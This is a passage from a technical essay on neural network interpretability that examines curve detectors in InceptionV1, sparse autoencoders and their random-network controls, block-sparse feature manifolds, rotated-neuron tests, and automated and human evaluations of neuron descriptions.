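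The number of curve features also depends on the size of the dictionary, which is the number of directions the researcher allows. Twelve curve features would cover 30 degrees each, and 36 would cover 10 degrees each. Fel and colleagues call this multiplicity an artifact of the method because, in their analysis, a single continuous structure contains all the orientations. On that view, neither the ten neurons nor any larger set of directions gives the correct number of curve features. This does not affect the evidence that the layer represents the orientation of curves.

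### Features in untrained networks

Another objection is that autoencoders might find nameable features even in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). A second language model described each feature and then used the description to judge which words activated it. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. When every word received a new random code each time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance.

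Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already a sparse mixture of recognisable things, and that a random network may preserve this structure. However, the features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, whereas those of trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers. An earlier study of one-layer models also found that trained networks scored higher than random ones.

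An autoencoder might also find colour or texture features in an untrained InceptionV1. Gorton does not report a control with an untrained network, and this omission probably matters more for simple features, such as brightness gradients, than for curve features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) replaced part of the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed the autoencoder's directions at random values, allowed them to move only about 37 degrees from a random start, or fixed the encoder. The table compares these restricted versions with ordinary autoencoders on activity from language models.

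| Measure | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detection of known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Because the differences are small, a good score on these tests does not establish that an autoencoder has learned the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features stored in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

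*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) argues that if networks use superposition, sparse autoencoders should recover the underlying features. The artificial data was designed to have superposition, but most of the autoencoders still failed. The test was harder than Gorton's task in one respect, because its dictionaries had 32 directions per dimension and hers had at most eight per neuron. Korznikov and colleagues note that recovery is easier with smaller dictionaries.

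The most direct evidence on recent vision models comes from *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026). They trained three types of autoencoder on three vision models and three sets of photographs. They cut each photograph into 16 squares and had one model caption every square. A language model then used captions and activations from five photographs to infer what a feature responds to, and predicted the feature's activation in the squares of ten other photographs. A feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activations.

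The autoencoders' reconstructions explained 89% to 99% of the variance in the activity, but their average caption scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. A separate measure of whether each feature responds to similar images was also low and did not agree with the caption score. A survey of 16 people on two features gave scores that correlated with the language model's at 0.62, with a wide margin of error (0.13 to 0.87).

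The captions can also cause a low score. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions discard visual detail, and most of the resulting explanations used rather generic words. Curve features would probably score poorly, since a caption such as "a curved grey edge" omits orientation. Gorton could vary exactly that property by using drawn curves, so her evidence for curve features is stronger than a score of this kind, even though it covers far fewer features.

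Researchers can defend the method without claiming that every learned direction is real. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features as hypotheses that researchers should test through controlled experiments and by intervening in the model. On this view, unstable or meaningless directions waste researchers' time but do not discredit the features that pass these tests. The scores from random controls are still a problem for the claim that most features pass.

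### From neurons to directions

Polysemantic neurons show that not every neuron tracks one nameable property. They don't contradict *Zoom In*, which makes a claim only about the typical neuron or direction. But 3b:359 and neuron 376 are both in the best-studied layer of InceptionV1, so the exceptions are not confined to the deep layers. Researchers can't assume that a neuron has only one meaning just because its neighbours do.

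The findings about the ten curve detectors remain fairly sound. The autoencoder recovered close matches to the detectors, and the analysis of their circuits does not depend on the new method.

The claim that networks learn meaningful features becomes easier to defend but harder to test if features can be directions as well as single neurons. A layer has a fixed number of neurons, so others can check a claim that most of them are meaningful by counting how many are. But a layer has unlimited directions, and a researcher who searches through enough of them will find some that look meaningful. Claims about directions therefore need controls that claims about neurons did not: comparisons with other seeds and untrained networks, and evidence that later layers use the direction.

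*Toy Models of Superposition* suggests defining a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. This definition would make the claim easier to test. In wider versions of InceptionV1, cats and cars should separate into different neurons, and curve neurons should appear at the orientations that are now missing. If wider networks kept mixing cats with cars, accidents of training would explain 4e:55 better than a shortage of neurons would.

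## Whether the unit is a neuron, a direction or a continuous surface

If any direction in a layer can be a feature, each neuron is only one of infinitely many directions, and there is no obvious reason why neurons in particular should be meaningful. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, concluded that neurons are no more meaningful than random directions. Bau and colleagues tested this conclusion in 2017 and found that neurons are more meaningful than random directions.

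### Random directions and rotated neurons

Szegedy and colleagues took images that a network had not seen in training and picked those that activated a chosen neuron most. They then did the same for random weighted combinations of neurons. In both cases they looked for images x that maximise

φ(x) · v

Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated a single neuron with those whose layer activations lay furthest along a random direction. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the digits that most activated one neuron shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, while those furthest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs. The researchers inferred that meaning lies in a layer's activity as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

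Bau and colleagues used their overlap score instead of judging the images by eye. They applied a random rotation Q to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, which replaced the neurons with 256 mixtures at right angles to one another. For example, take one neuron w for wheels and one neuron n for windows. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

r₁ = 0.71w + 0.71n

r₂ = 0.71n − 0.71w

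A wheel alone (w = 1, n = 0) and a window alone (w = 0, n = 1) both give r₁ = 0.71, so r₁ alone can't distinguish them. Together, r₁ and r₂ still contain all the information, because 0.71(r₁ − r₂) recovers w.

The full rotation reduced the number of matched concepts by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. If most directions were interpretable, the number should have stayed about the same. In the longer version of the study, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on ImageNet and on Places365, and the number fell in both.

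The rotation left far fewer interpretable neurons but barely changed how well the network could classify scenes. Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet and retrained the layers above them from scratch, once with the original activations and once with rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

The two studies disagree mainly because they measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the few images that activated each direction most strongly, but the top examples for any direction often resemble one another, as the random directions in BERT illustrate. The overlap score covers the strongest 0.5% of positions and compares them with every labelled region in the collection. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the top photographs for one rotated direction consistently seem to show heads, but the direction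 matches labelled heads less well than the best single neuron does.

ReLU can lead training to favour the neurons' own axes, because it acts on each neuron separately and its effect therefore depends on the choice of axes. For example, it changes the pre-activations (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees to (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again.

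Separately trained networks also seem to develop similar axes. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which many neurons matched one to one across networks with different random starting weights. Such matches would be rare if all axes were equally good, because each network would end up with its own rotation. The strength of this tendency varies with training conditions. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values during training, accuracy rose slightly but fewer neurons matched concepts. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the axes to rotate as the network learns.

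The rotation test refutes the idea that any direction is as good as a neuron, but it doesn't show that neurons are the best directions. A random direction in a layer of 256 neurons typically gives each neuron a weight of about 1/16, so it mixes nearly all of them. If the network stored its features along a few directions that were not neurons, a random rotation would almost always miss those too. The test is therefore not evidence against the directions that sparse autoencoders find.

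### Two numbers for ten neurons

Orientation varies continuously, which makes it awkward to treat either a neuron or a direction as the unit that represents it. In a population code, many neurons jointly represent such a property, and each responds to a range of values that overlaps with its neighbours' ranges. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* notes that neuroscientists have found or proposed population codes in many parts of the brain, especially the motor cortex.

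Suppose ten curve neurons have preferred orientations θ₁ to θ₁₀, and the pre-activation of neuron i for a curve at orientation θ is

cos(θ − θᵢ) = cos θ cos θᵢ + sin θ sin θᵢ

Each neuron's cos θᵢ and sin θᵢ are fixed, so the two numbers cos θ and sin θ determine all ten pre-activations. An eleventh neuron at any other orientation would add no information. For a curve at 30 degrees, cos θ is 0.87 and sin θ is 0.5. A neuron that prefers 60 degrees has the fixed values 0.5 and 0.87, so its pre-activation is 0.87 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.87.

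The ten pre-activations are the coordinates of a point in ten-dimensional space. As the drawn curve rotates through 360 degrees, the point traces a circle in a plane. This circle is a simple example of a feature manifold, which is a continuous curve or surface in activation space along which a property varies.

A cosine is a very broad tuning curve, because it is still at half its maximum 60 degrees from the preferred orientation. Narrower tuning requires higher harmonics, which are components that repeat two, three or more times per turn. The table shows three possible tuning curves, with θ now measured from the preferred orientation.

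| Response | 0° | 60° | 90° | 180° | Highest harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + cos θ)/2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | First |
| Its square | 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 | Second |
| Its cube | 1 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0 | Third |

Multiplying out the square gives

3/8 + ½ cos θ + ⅛ cos 2θ

Each harmonic k adds two numbers, cos kθ and sin kθ, so a family of neurons with the cubed tuning curve needs six numbers instead of two. ReLU also adds harmonics. If it removes the negative half of a plain cosine, the first harmonic accounts for about 84% of the resulting curve's variance and the second for 15%. A single angle still determines every neuron's response, but the path that the responses trace through activation space as the angle changes no longer fits in a plane.

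### One block for every orientation

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction and one strength, so it has to divide a circle of orientations into slices. Gorton found features of this kind in the gaps between the known curve neurons. In June 2026, Fel and colleagues, a group that includes Cammarata, proposed a method that can keep the circle together. Their block-sparse featurizer learns groups of directions, called blocks, and keeps or discards each block as a whole:

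x̂ = Σ z_g D_g

Here x̂ is the reconstructed activity, D_g contains the directions of block g, and z_g is a list of coordinates, one for each direction. For each input, the featurizer keeps the k longest z_g and sets the others to zero. In the version used for curves, the directions within a block are at right angles to each other, and the encoder and decoder share them.

The length of z_g measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction describes which variety of the feature it is. In a two-dimensional block, a curve at 30 degrees might have the coordinates (1.73, 1) and a curve at 120 degrees (−1, 1.73). Both vectors have length 2, so the block is equally active for each curve, but the vectors are 90 degrees apart. An ordinary autoencoder would need several features to cover the same circle, partly because its activations can't be negative.

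In InceptionV1, the block that stayed active for curves at every orientation had 16 dimensions. Its first three harmonics, which span six dimensions, account for 89% of the variance, but the plane of the first harmonic accounts for only 59%.

Fel and colleagues ran two control inputs through the same block as a baseline for the higher harmonics. One contained only the first harmonic of the network's response. The other also contained random noise with as much energy as the harmonics it replaced. If the block itself created higher harmonics, they should have appeared in both controls.

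| Share of variance (%) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the curve block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Raw response of the network | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Control with the first harmonic only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control with added noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Calculated for bell-shaped tuning curves | 43 | 30 | 16 | 7 |

The controls show that the second and third harmonics come from the network. They don't show that the network uses a special code for orientation, because separate curve detectors would produce the same harmonics. If every neuron in a family has a bell-shaped tuning curve with a standard deviation of σ (in radians), the variance in harmonic k is proportional to

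exp(−k²σ²)

The number of neurons and the spacing of their preferred orientations do not affect the shares. The last row of the table uses a standard deviation of 20 degrees, chosen to fit the raw response, and matches it fairly closely. The real neurons' tuning curves are not identical, but ordinary detectors that each respond to a limited range of orientations are enough to explain most of the pattern. White noise is an easy baseline to beat because it spreads its variance over hundreds of harmonics, while any smooth tuning curve concentrates it in the first few.

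### Echoes and the second harmonic

Fel and colleagues say that curve neurons whose response repeats every 180 degrees read from the second harmonic. In conv2d2 and 3a, the echoes are weaker than the main peaks, so the neurons there would also need some of the first harmonic.

A tuning curve can have a second harmonic without having an echo. In the squared tuning curve above, the constant (3/8), the first harmonic (−½) and the second harmonic (+⅛) sum to zero at 180 degrees, so there is no response there. The clean detectors in 3b could have a large second harmonic for this reason alone. We therefore can't infer much about echoes from the second harmonic's 18% share in the block unless we also know how the harmonics combine in each neuron.

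"Reading" is a stronger claim, because a neuron can take input only from earlier layers. Fel and colleagues place the curve neurons in the "early layers" of InceptionV1 without naming the layer they analysed. Their comparison with the well-known curve family suggests 3b, but a block in 3b could not supply input to the curve neurons in conv2d2 or 3a. For those neurons, the second harmonic would describe the response but not cause it. To establish the source, researchers would have to find the harmonic in the preceding layer and trace the weights from there.

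### Whether larger blocks win automatically

A block with 16 dimensions can represent more than a single direction can, so it is unsurprising that one block covers more orientations than one autoencoder feature. Even ten unrelated neurons would fit in the block, each on its own axis. The result is informative because training put the curve directions into the same block without any labels for curves or orientations.

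Fel and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction always improves as blocks grow. To compare block sizes more fairly, they calculated how many bits one would need to transmit the activity of DINOv3 at a fixed level of accuracy:

total = which blocks are active + their coordinates + remaining error + share of the dictionary

Larger blocks leave less error to transmit but require more coordinates and a larger dictionary. They save bits when several directions tend to be active together. Identifying 8 active blocks among 4,096 takes about 81 bits. If each block has three directions, an ordinary autoencoder with the same directions would have to identify 24 active directions among 12,288, which takes about 247 bits.

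With 20% of the variance left unexplained, the version with right-angled directions needed the fewest bits when blocks had two to four dimensions. Single directions needed more bits at every number of blocks they tested. Very large blocks also needed more, so this measure does not automatically favor larger blocks. Fel and colleagues had found that losing this much of the variance barely affected classification, so the level isn't arbitrary. They also found that blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when 16 were available.

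The advantage of blocks over single directions is less certain than the overall trend suggests. The plotted comparisons fix the total number of blocks and the number active, so a code with blocks of three has three times as many directions as the autoencoder it is compared with. The bit count accounts for the extra directions, but comparing the best autoencoder of any size with the best block code would be clearer. In the version with a separate encoder and decoder, the best block size was one, two or three, and a block size of one is an ordinary autoencoder. Fel and colleagues advise against relying on any exact best size, since the differences near the minimum are small.

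Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, also tested the method on artificial data made by adding up known circles, spheres and other shapes, four at a time. Blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. Goodfire notes that it let the autoencoder use its best directions, as many as the block had. The test was fair in that respect, but its data followed exactly the model that the featurizer assumes. The test therefore shows that blocks can recover manifolds where they exist, but it doesn't establish that InceptionV1 contains them.

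None of these comparisons shows how large a curve block in InceptionV1 should be. The bit count is for the last layer of DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels, and the group chose 16 dimensions for the curve block to leave plenty of room.

### A new description of the same detectors

The manifold is mostly another description of the ten detectors. A curve's orientation determines how strongly each neuron responds, and together the responses indicate the orientation. Goodfire similarly argues that no single autoencoder feature covers a curved manifold, but a group of features can reconstruct it. The ten neurons still have their own weights, and the network applies ReLU to each separately. The circle detectors in layer 4a take input from arches at the top and bowls at the bottom. The Fourier analysis doesn't contradict these findings.

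The new description has the advantage of not depending on how many neurons or autoencoder features divide up the circle. Fel and colleagues compare this to human vision, which combines the graded responses of its detectors to judge positions more finely than the detectors are spaced.

The manifold could replace the ten detectors as an explanation if later layers relied on parts of it that those neurons don't represent. The double curve neurons, for instance, may help to represent orientations in the gaps. To test this, researchers could leave the ten neurons intact, remove what the rest of the block contributes to the layer's activity, and show the network circles. If the circle detectors then failed to respond to arcs with orientations in the gaps, the ten neurons would be an incomplete account of how the network represents curves. If their responses didn't change, the rest of the block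 would matter little to circle detection.

Fel and colleagues intervened on a block in SDXL, an image generator. They fixed the block for pretzels at different values during generation, and the pictures changed in appearance but still showed pretzels. This shows that positions within a block can control what a generator draws. They did not intervene on the curve block, and they describe their evidence about InceptionV1 as "purely statistical".

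Blocks, like directions, treat a longer activation vector as more of the same feature, but *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* points out that scaling up a layer's activity can switch later neurons on or off. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, s − 3), where s is the strength of a curve. It outputs 0 when s is 2 and 1 when s is 4, so only the stronger curve activates it. Whichever unit researchers choose, a complete account of a feature has to include how later neurons respond at different strengths.

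### Whether "curve at orientation θ" is still a feature

A curve at 30 degrees counts as a feature under the definition in *Zoom In*, because how strongly an image contains one is a single number that depends on the image, and the property is easy to put into words. This holds whether the number comes from a neuron, an autoencoder feature or a position within a block.

Orientation as a whole fits the definition less neatly, because *Zoom In* requires a feature to be one number. Curves at 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost identical, but the numbers are far apart, so a continuous code for orientation needs at least two coordinates. Widening the definition to allow a few coordinates would solve this without making the feature harder to name, since "the orientation of a curve" is a simpler description than a list of ten preferred angles.

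The separate coordinates of a block are harder to name. People can describe a value that repeats every 120 degrees as a curve turns, but few would think of it as a property of an image. Fel and colleagues note that the featurizer's axes within a block are arbitrary, since any rotation of them would describe the same activity. Researchers therefore need to name only what the block represents and how that varies across it.

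Some other continuous features also have clear names. In DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found a block whose length followed the amount of sunlight on an object. They tested it on twelve three-dimensional models while moving an artificial sun, and it responded on all of them. This is similar to testing curve neurons with drawings, because the experimenters controlled the light directly. However, they found the block by ranking all the blocks by how closely each one followed the lighting of these same models, so new models would be a stricter test.

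Another DINOv3 block ranges from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. People can name the two ends, but the positions between them have no scale like the degrees used for a curve's orientation. Such a feature is meaningful in a looser sense, because its label describes roughly what it represents but not every value it can take.

Continuous features also make it harder to measure how much of a network people can name, because the number of features depends on whether researchers count neurons, autoencoder directions or blocks. Anyone who claims that most of a network's features are meaningful therefore has to specify which unit they are counting.

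## Putting features into words and testing them on people

Neuron 4a:406, which fires for the rims of cups and pans, could be called a faulty detector of upward-facing curves or, as the OpenAI group preferred, a detector of tilted circles. Both descriptions use ordinary words, so the neuron would count as meaningful under either. "Tilted circle" is better because it covers all three angles at which the neuron responds, while "upward-facing curve" needs a list of exceptions.

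Drawings could largely settle which of the two descriptions is better, because the descriptions lead to different predictions. A curve detector should respond about as strongly to a single upward arc as to a complete ellipse, whereas a detector for tilted circles should respond clearly more strongly to the ellipse. If a plain drawn ellipse failed to excite the neuron, "rims of cups and pans" would be more accurate than either description.

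In his 2020 slides, Olah gives a similar example from the next layer. The photographs that excite neuron 4b:409 show dogs' heads, but a neuron that detected snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads, might respond to the same photographs. He prefers the label "dog head" because the feature visualization combines a snout, eyes and fur in one arrangement.

Olah based his estimate that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's neurons quite well on judgements like these. If his figure of 80% for early vision refers to the 1,056 neurons in the five layers up to 3b, the group understood about 845 of them. That leaves about 2,150 of the remaining 8,900 (roughly 24%). The slides don't define a test that a neuron had to pass to count as understood. The other neurons may still be meaningful, since the group may not have worked them out yet. Olah noted that some networks, such as those trained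 to play Atari games, mostly don't seem to learn meaningful features.

Finding a sentence for a feature is only a weak test of whether it is articulable. A stricter test is whether another person can use the description to predict the neuron's response to new images. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes neurons that could pass this test, since a person who reads "fine detail on one side, a smooth area on the other" can look for that in any photograph. A list of a thousand photographs that excite a neuron would fail, because it gives no help with the next photograph. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation in much the same way:

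usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

### Descriptions written by a program

Networks have too many neurons for people to describe them all by hand. Network Dissection automated the task but could only choose names from a fixed list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes its own phrases.

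MILAN starts from the 15 images that activate a neuron most and highlights the regions where the neuron is most active. To train it, the researchers showed sets like this for 20,000 neurons from seven networks to paid workers, who described what the regions had in common. Three workers described each neuron. From these 60,000 descriptions, one model learned to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the regions E with the words d. Another learned p(d), the probability that a person would use those words for any neuron at all. MILAN generates a set of candidate descriptions and picks the one with the highest value of

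log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

MILAN scores a description d of the image regions E that most activate a neuron as log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d). The second term favours descriptions that people rarely use, which tend to be more specific. For example, one neuron in a scene classifier responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. If p(d | E) is 10% for "grass" and 8% for "grass near animals", and p(d) is 5% and 0.01% respectively, the scores using natural logarithms are −1.70 and −0.68, so MILAN picks "grass near animals".

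Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with the workers' using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On four networks left out of the training data, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, while the labels from Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. MILAN's errors included mistaking brass instruments for noodle dishes and leaving cupcakes out of its description of a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes.

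The workers had seen only the images that activated each neuron most strongly, so their agreement with the program shows that it can summarise those images somewhat as a person would, but not that the summary is true of the neuron. Hernandez and colleagues treat the comparison mainly as a sanity check.

Later programs describe neurons in other ways. CLIP-Dissect matches neurons to concepts using the CLIP model instead of labelled images, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. MAIA gives a language model tools to look at the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images and edit existing ones. It can therefore test what makes the neuron fire, for instance by removing the wheels from a picture of a car and checking whether the neuron still responds.

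In *LINE* (2026), a language model proposes concepts over several rounds, and the program scores each concept by the neuron's activation. The search starts from the neuron's responses to 50 images from each of 1,000 categories. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) objects that earlier programs, including MAIA, concentrate on images that strongly activate a neuron. These programs may therefore produce a description even for a neuron with no well-defined function.

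### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to explain why a description can fit the images that activate a neuron most and still be wrong. The neuron in the example receives six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires only for the pets. The table gives scores for four descriptions of the neuron.

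| Description | Share of the neuron's firings that fit | Share of fitting images that make it fire | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron fires for pets but not for other animals, someone who looks only at the images that make it fire will find "animal" as good a description as "pet", because both fit every image. The mistake shows up only in images of other animals, where the neuron doesn't fire. In Gale and colleagues' terms, checking the top images measures precision and ignores recall. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms, because they measure how well the description predicts the neuron's activity rather than how well the neuron detects the category.

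They then ran two checks on 18 scores that researchers use or could use to measure how well a description fits a neuron. In the first, they started with a correct description and randomly removed half of the images that fit it, which makes the description too narrow. In the second, they added random images until twice as many fit, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall both times. A score based only on the images that activate the neuron most didn't fall for any neuron when the description became too broad. Only five scores passed both checks, including intersection over union (IoU) and the ordinary correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept.

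Many scores failed because most features are rare. If a neuron fires for 10 images out of 10,000, a description that fits those 10 and 10 others is still correct for 99.9% of all images. The description's IoU is only 0.5, because half of the images it fits don't excite the neuron.

Tests on generated images err in the opposite direction, by favoring descriptions that are too narrow. If a neuron fires for all cats but is described as responding to black cats, the generated images will show only black cats, and the description will look perfect. This also limits what Lad and colleagues' descriptions of monkey neurons can establish.

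### Predicting ordinary activations

In their crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues measured the correlation between descriptions and activations over ImageNet's whole validation set, including the many images that barely activate a neuron. Having three people label every image for one description would have cost about $600, so they showed workers 90 images per description and favoured those most likely to affect the result. To correct for this, they gave favoured images less weight, so an image ten times as likely to appear as under random sampling counted a tenth as much. With two workers per image, each description cost 72 cents.

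The study covered 100 neurons from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer. The table gives the average correlation for five programs.

| Program | How it finds a description | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the whole range of activations | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches concepts with the help of CLIP | 0.16 |
| MAIA | Language model runs experiments | 0.12 |
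| INVERT | Chooses among category labels | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language model summarises top images | 0.12 |

Even the best of these correlations accounts for less than 4% of the variation in activity (0.19 squared). The programs built on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think the language-model programs focus too much on the images that activate a neuron most strongly and vary more in quality from neuron to neuron.

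A perfect correlation was not possible, because the workers only marked whether a concept was present, while a neuron can fire weakly or strongly. For example, neuron 3b:379 fires in 11% of cases, and its activations follow an exponential distribution. A description that perfectly predicted when the neuron fires, but not how strongly, would have a correlation of about 0.69. Workers also mislabelled about 13% of images in a trial run, which can hide a rare concept among false positives. But when a vision-language model did the labelling, the best program's single-concept descriptions still reached only 0.24 for the ResNet and 0.30 for the transformer.

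These results are evidence against the claim that a short phrase captures what a neuron in a late layer does. They don't extend to curve detectors, because the study tested no early layers and the programs' vocabularies may describe objects better than orientations. A description such as "curve" would also score badly for a neuron that responds to curves in only one orientation.

### Larger networks are not easier to read

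*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks have clearer neurons, as they might if they use their extra room to give each feature its own neuron. The study used the forced-choice task from Borowski and colleagues' experiments to compare nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, others on 400 million images collected from the web.

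More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen neurons. With photographs as reference images, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. They did slightly worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on InceptionV1. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate networks were no easier to interpret from photographs. They tended to be harder to interpret from feature visualizations.

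Photographs helped people more than visualizations did for every network, even a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, whose visualizations were clearly more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. Zimmermann and colleagues also warn that people's scores fell dramatically when the task became harder, so the 80% figure applies only to the easiest comparisons.

The study tested single neurons, so it can't rule out that larger networks have clearer directions. A larger network may also use its extra neurons to store more features instead of separating the ones it already has. The result still doesn't support the hope that polysemantic neurons would disappear as networks grew.

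### Good answers from uninformative examples

The forced-choice task has a weakness that limits how well these scores can be compared. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that people can sometimes choose correctly by elimination. If the reference images that excite a neuron least all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, participants can pick the other photograph without knowing what the neuron detects.

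To measure this effect, they repeated the task for two of the nine networks and replaced the reference images that most excite the neuron with images from the middle of its range (rank 25,000 out of 50,000). These contain little or no information about what excites the neuron, so people who relied on them should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0% on the ResNet-50 and 46 people scored 53.6% on the transformer ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

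The earlier study ranked the ResNet-50 above the transformer. The next table shows that study's scores with two corrections. The first subtracts the control score, as Colin and colleagues do, and the second divides the resulting gain by the largest gain possible.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain in percentage points | 23 | 26 |
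| Gain as a share of the largest possible gain | 58% | 57% |

Subtraction reverses the ranking, as Colin and colleagues report. In the last row, the two networks are practically equal because the ResNet-50 started closer to 100%. The control is therefore good evidence that the old ranking is unreliable, but weak evidence for the opposite one. The starting points of the other seven networks remain unknown, so scale could have a small or moderate benefit that their scores don't show, although a very large one is unlikely.

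Colin and colleagues report that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the test in 2024 by replacing human participants with a measure of how similar images look to people. The measure correlated with human results and let the researchers test far more neurons. Differences between networks came mainly from a minority of very hard-to-interpret neurons, which the researchers linked to superposition. But a program that compares images may also benefit from elimination, so its agreement with people on this task doesn't prove that it measures understanding.

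### Pointing to a feature and naming it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that people cannot solve by ruling out a wrong option. They tested six vision transformers: two trained to classify labelled photographs, and four foundation models, which are trained on large collections without such category labels and can be used for many tasks. Because single neurons are often polysemantic, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model's last layer. They then chose 559 ImageNet photographs and selected the three autoencoder features that mattered most to the classification of each one. This gave 545 to 1,305 different features per model.

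Participants saw a feature visualization, the nine photographs that activated the feature most, and heatmaps of where it fired in each one. In one task, they clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire. In the other, they described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The score for a click, called localizability, depends on a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels no hotter than the one clicked, and m the share no hotter than the average. The score is

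0.5 · p / m, if p is below m

0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If a feature is concentrated in a small area, m might be 0.8, and a click with p = 0.9 scores 0.75. If the feature is diffuse and m is 0.5, a click with the same p scores 0.9.

For the written descriptions, plausibility measures how well a sentence matches the top photographs according to CLIP. Chance-level plausibility is 0.19. Agreement measures how similar different people's sentences are. Localizability values in the table are multiplied by 100.

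| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below the similarly sized ViT-B trained on labels. People were most confident about DINOv2, but they were worst at locating its features and agreed least on what those features were. People's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore a poor guide to whether they are right, which is also a reason for caution about the 3,000 neurons that one group believed it understood.

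Random clicking averages 0.5 for the diffuse feature in the example but 0.35 for the concentrated one, so a score of 0.5 isn't always chance level. This difference slightly favours diffuse features, which are more common in the foundation models, so it can't explain why those models did worse.

A more serious concern is that people tend to click on the main object in a photograph. Colin and colleagues chose features that were important for classifying the photograph, so many of them probably fire on that object. Someone who didn't understand the feature could then do well by clicking on the turtle in a picture of a turtle. This might raise scores more for models trained to name ImageNet's categories than for models trained on other material. A control group that clicked without seeing any examples would measure this effect.

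Plausibility also has the weakness Oikarinen and colleagues identified, because it compares a description only with the images that activate the feature most. If a person wrote "animal" for a feature that responds only to pets, the score might not reveal the mistake.

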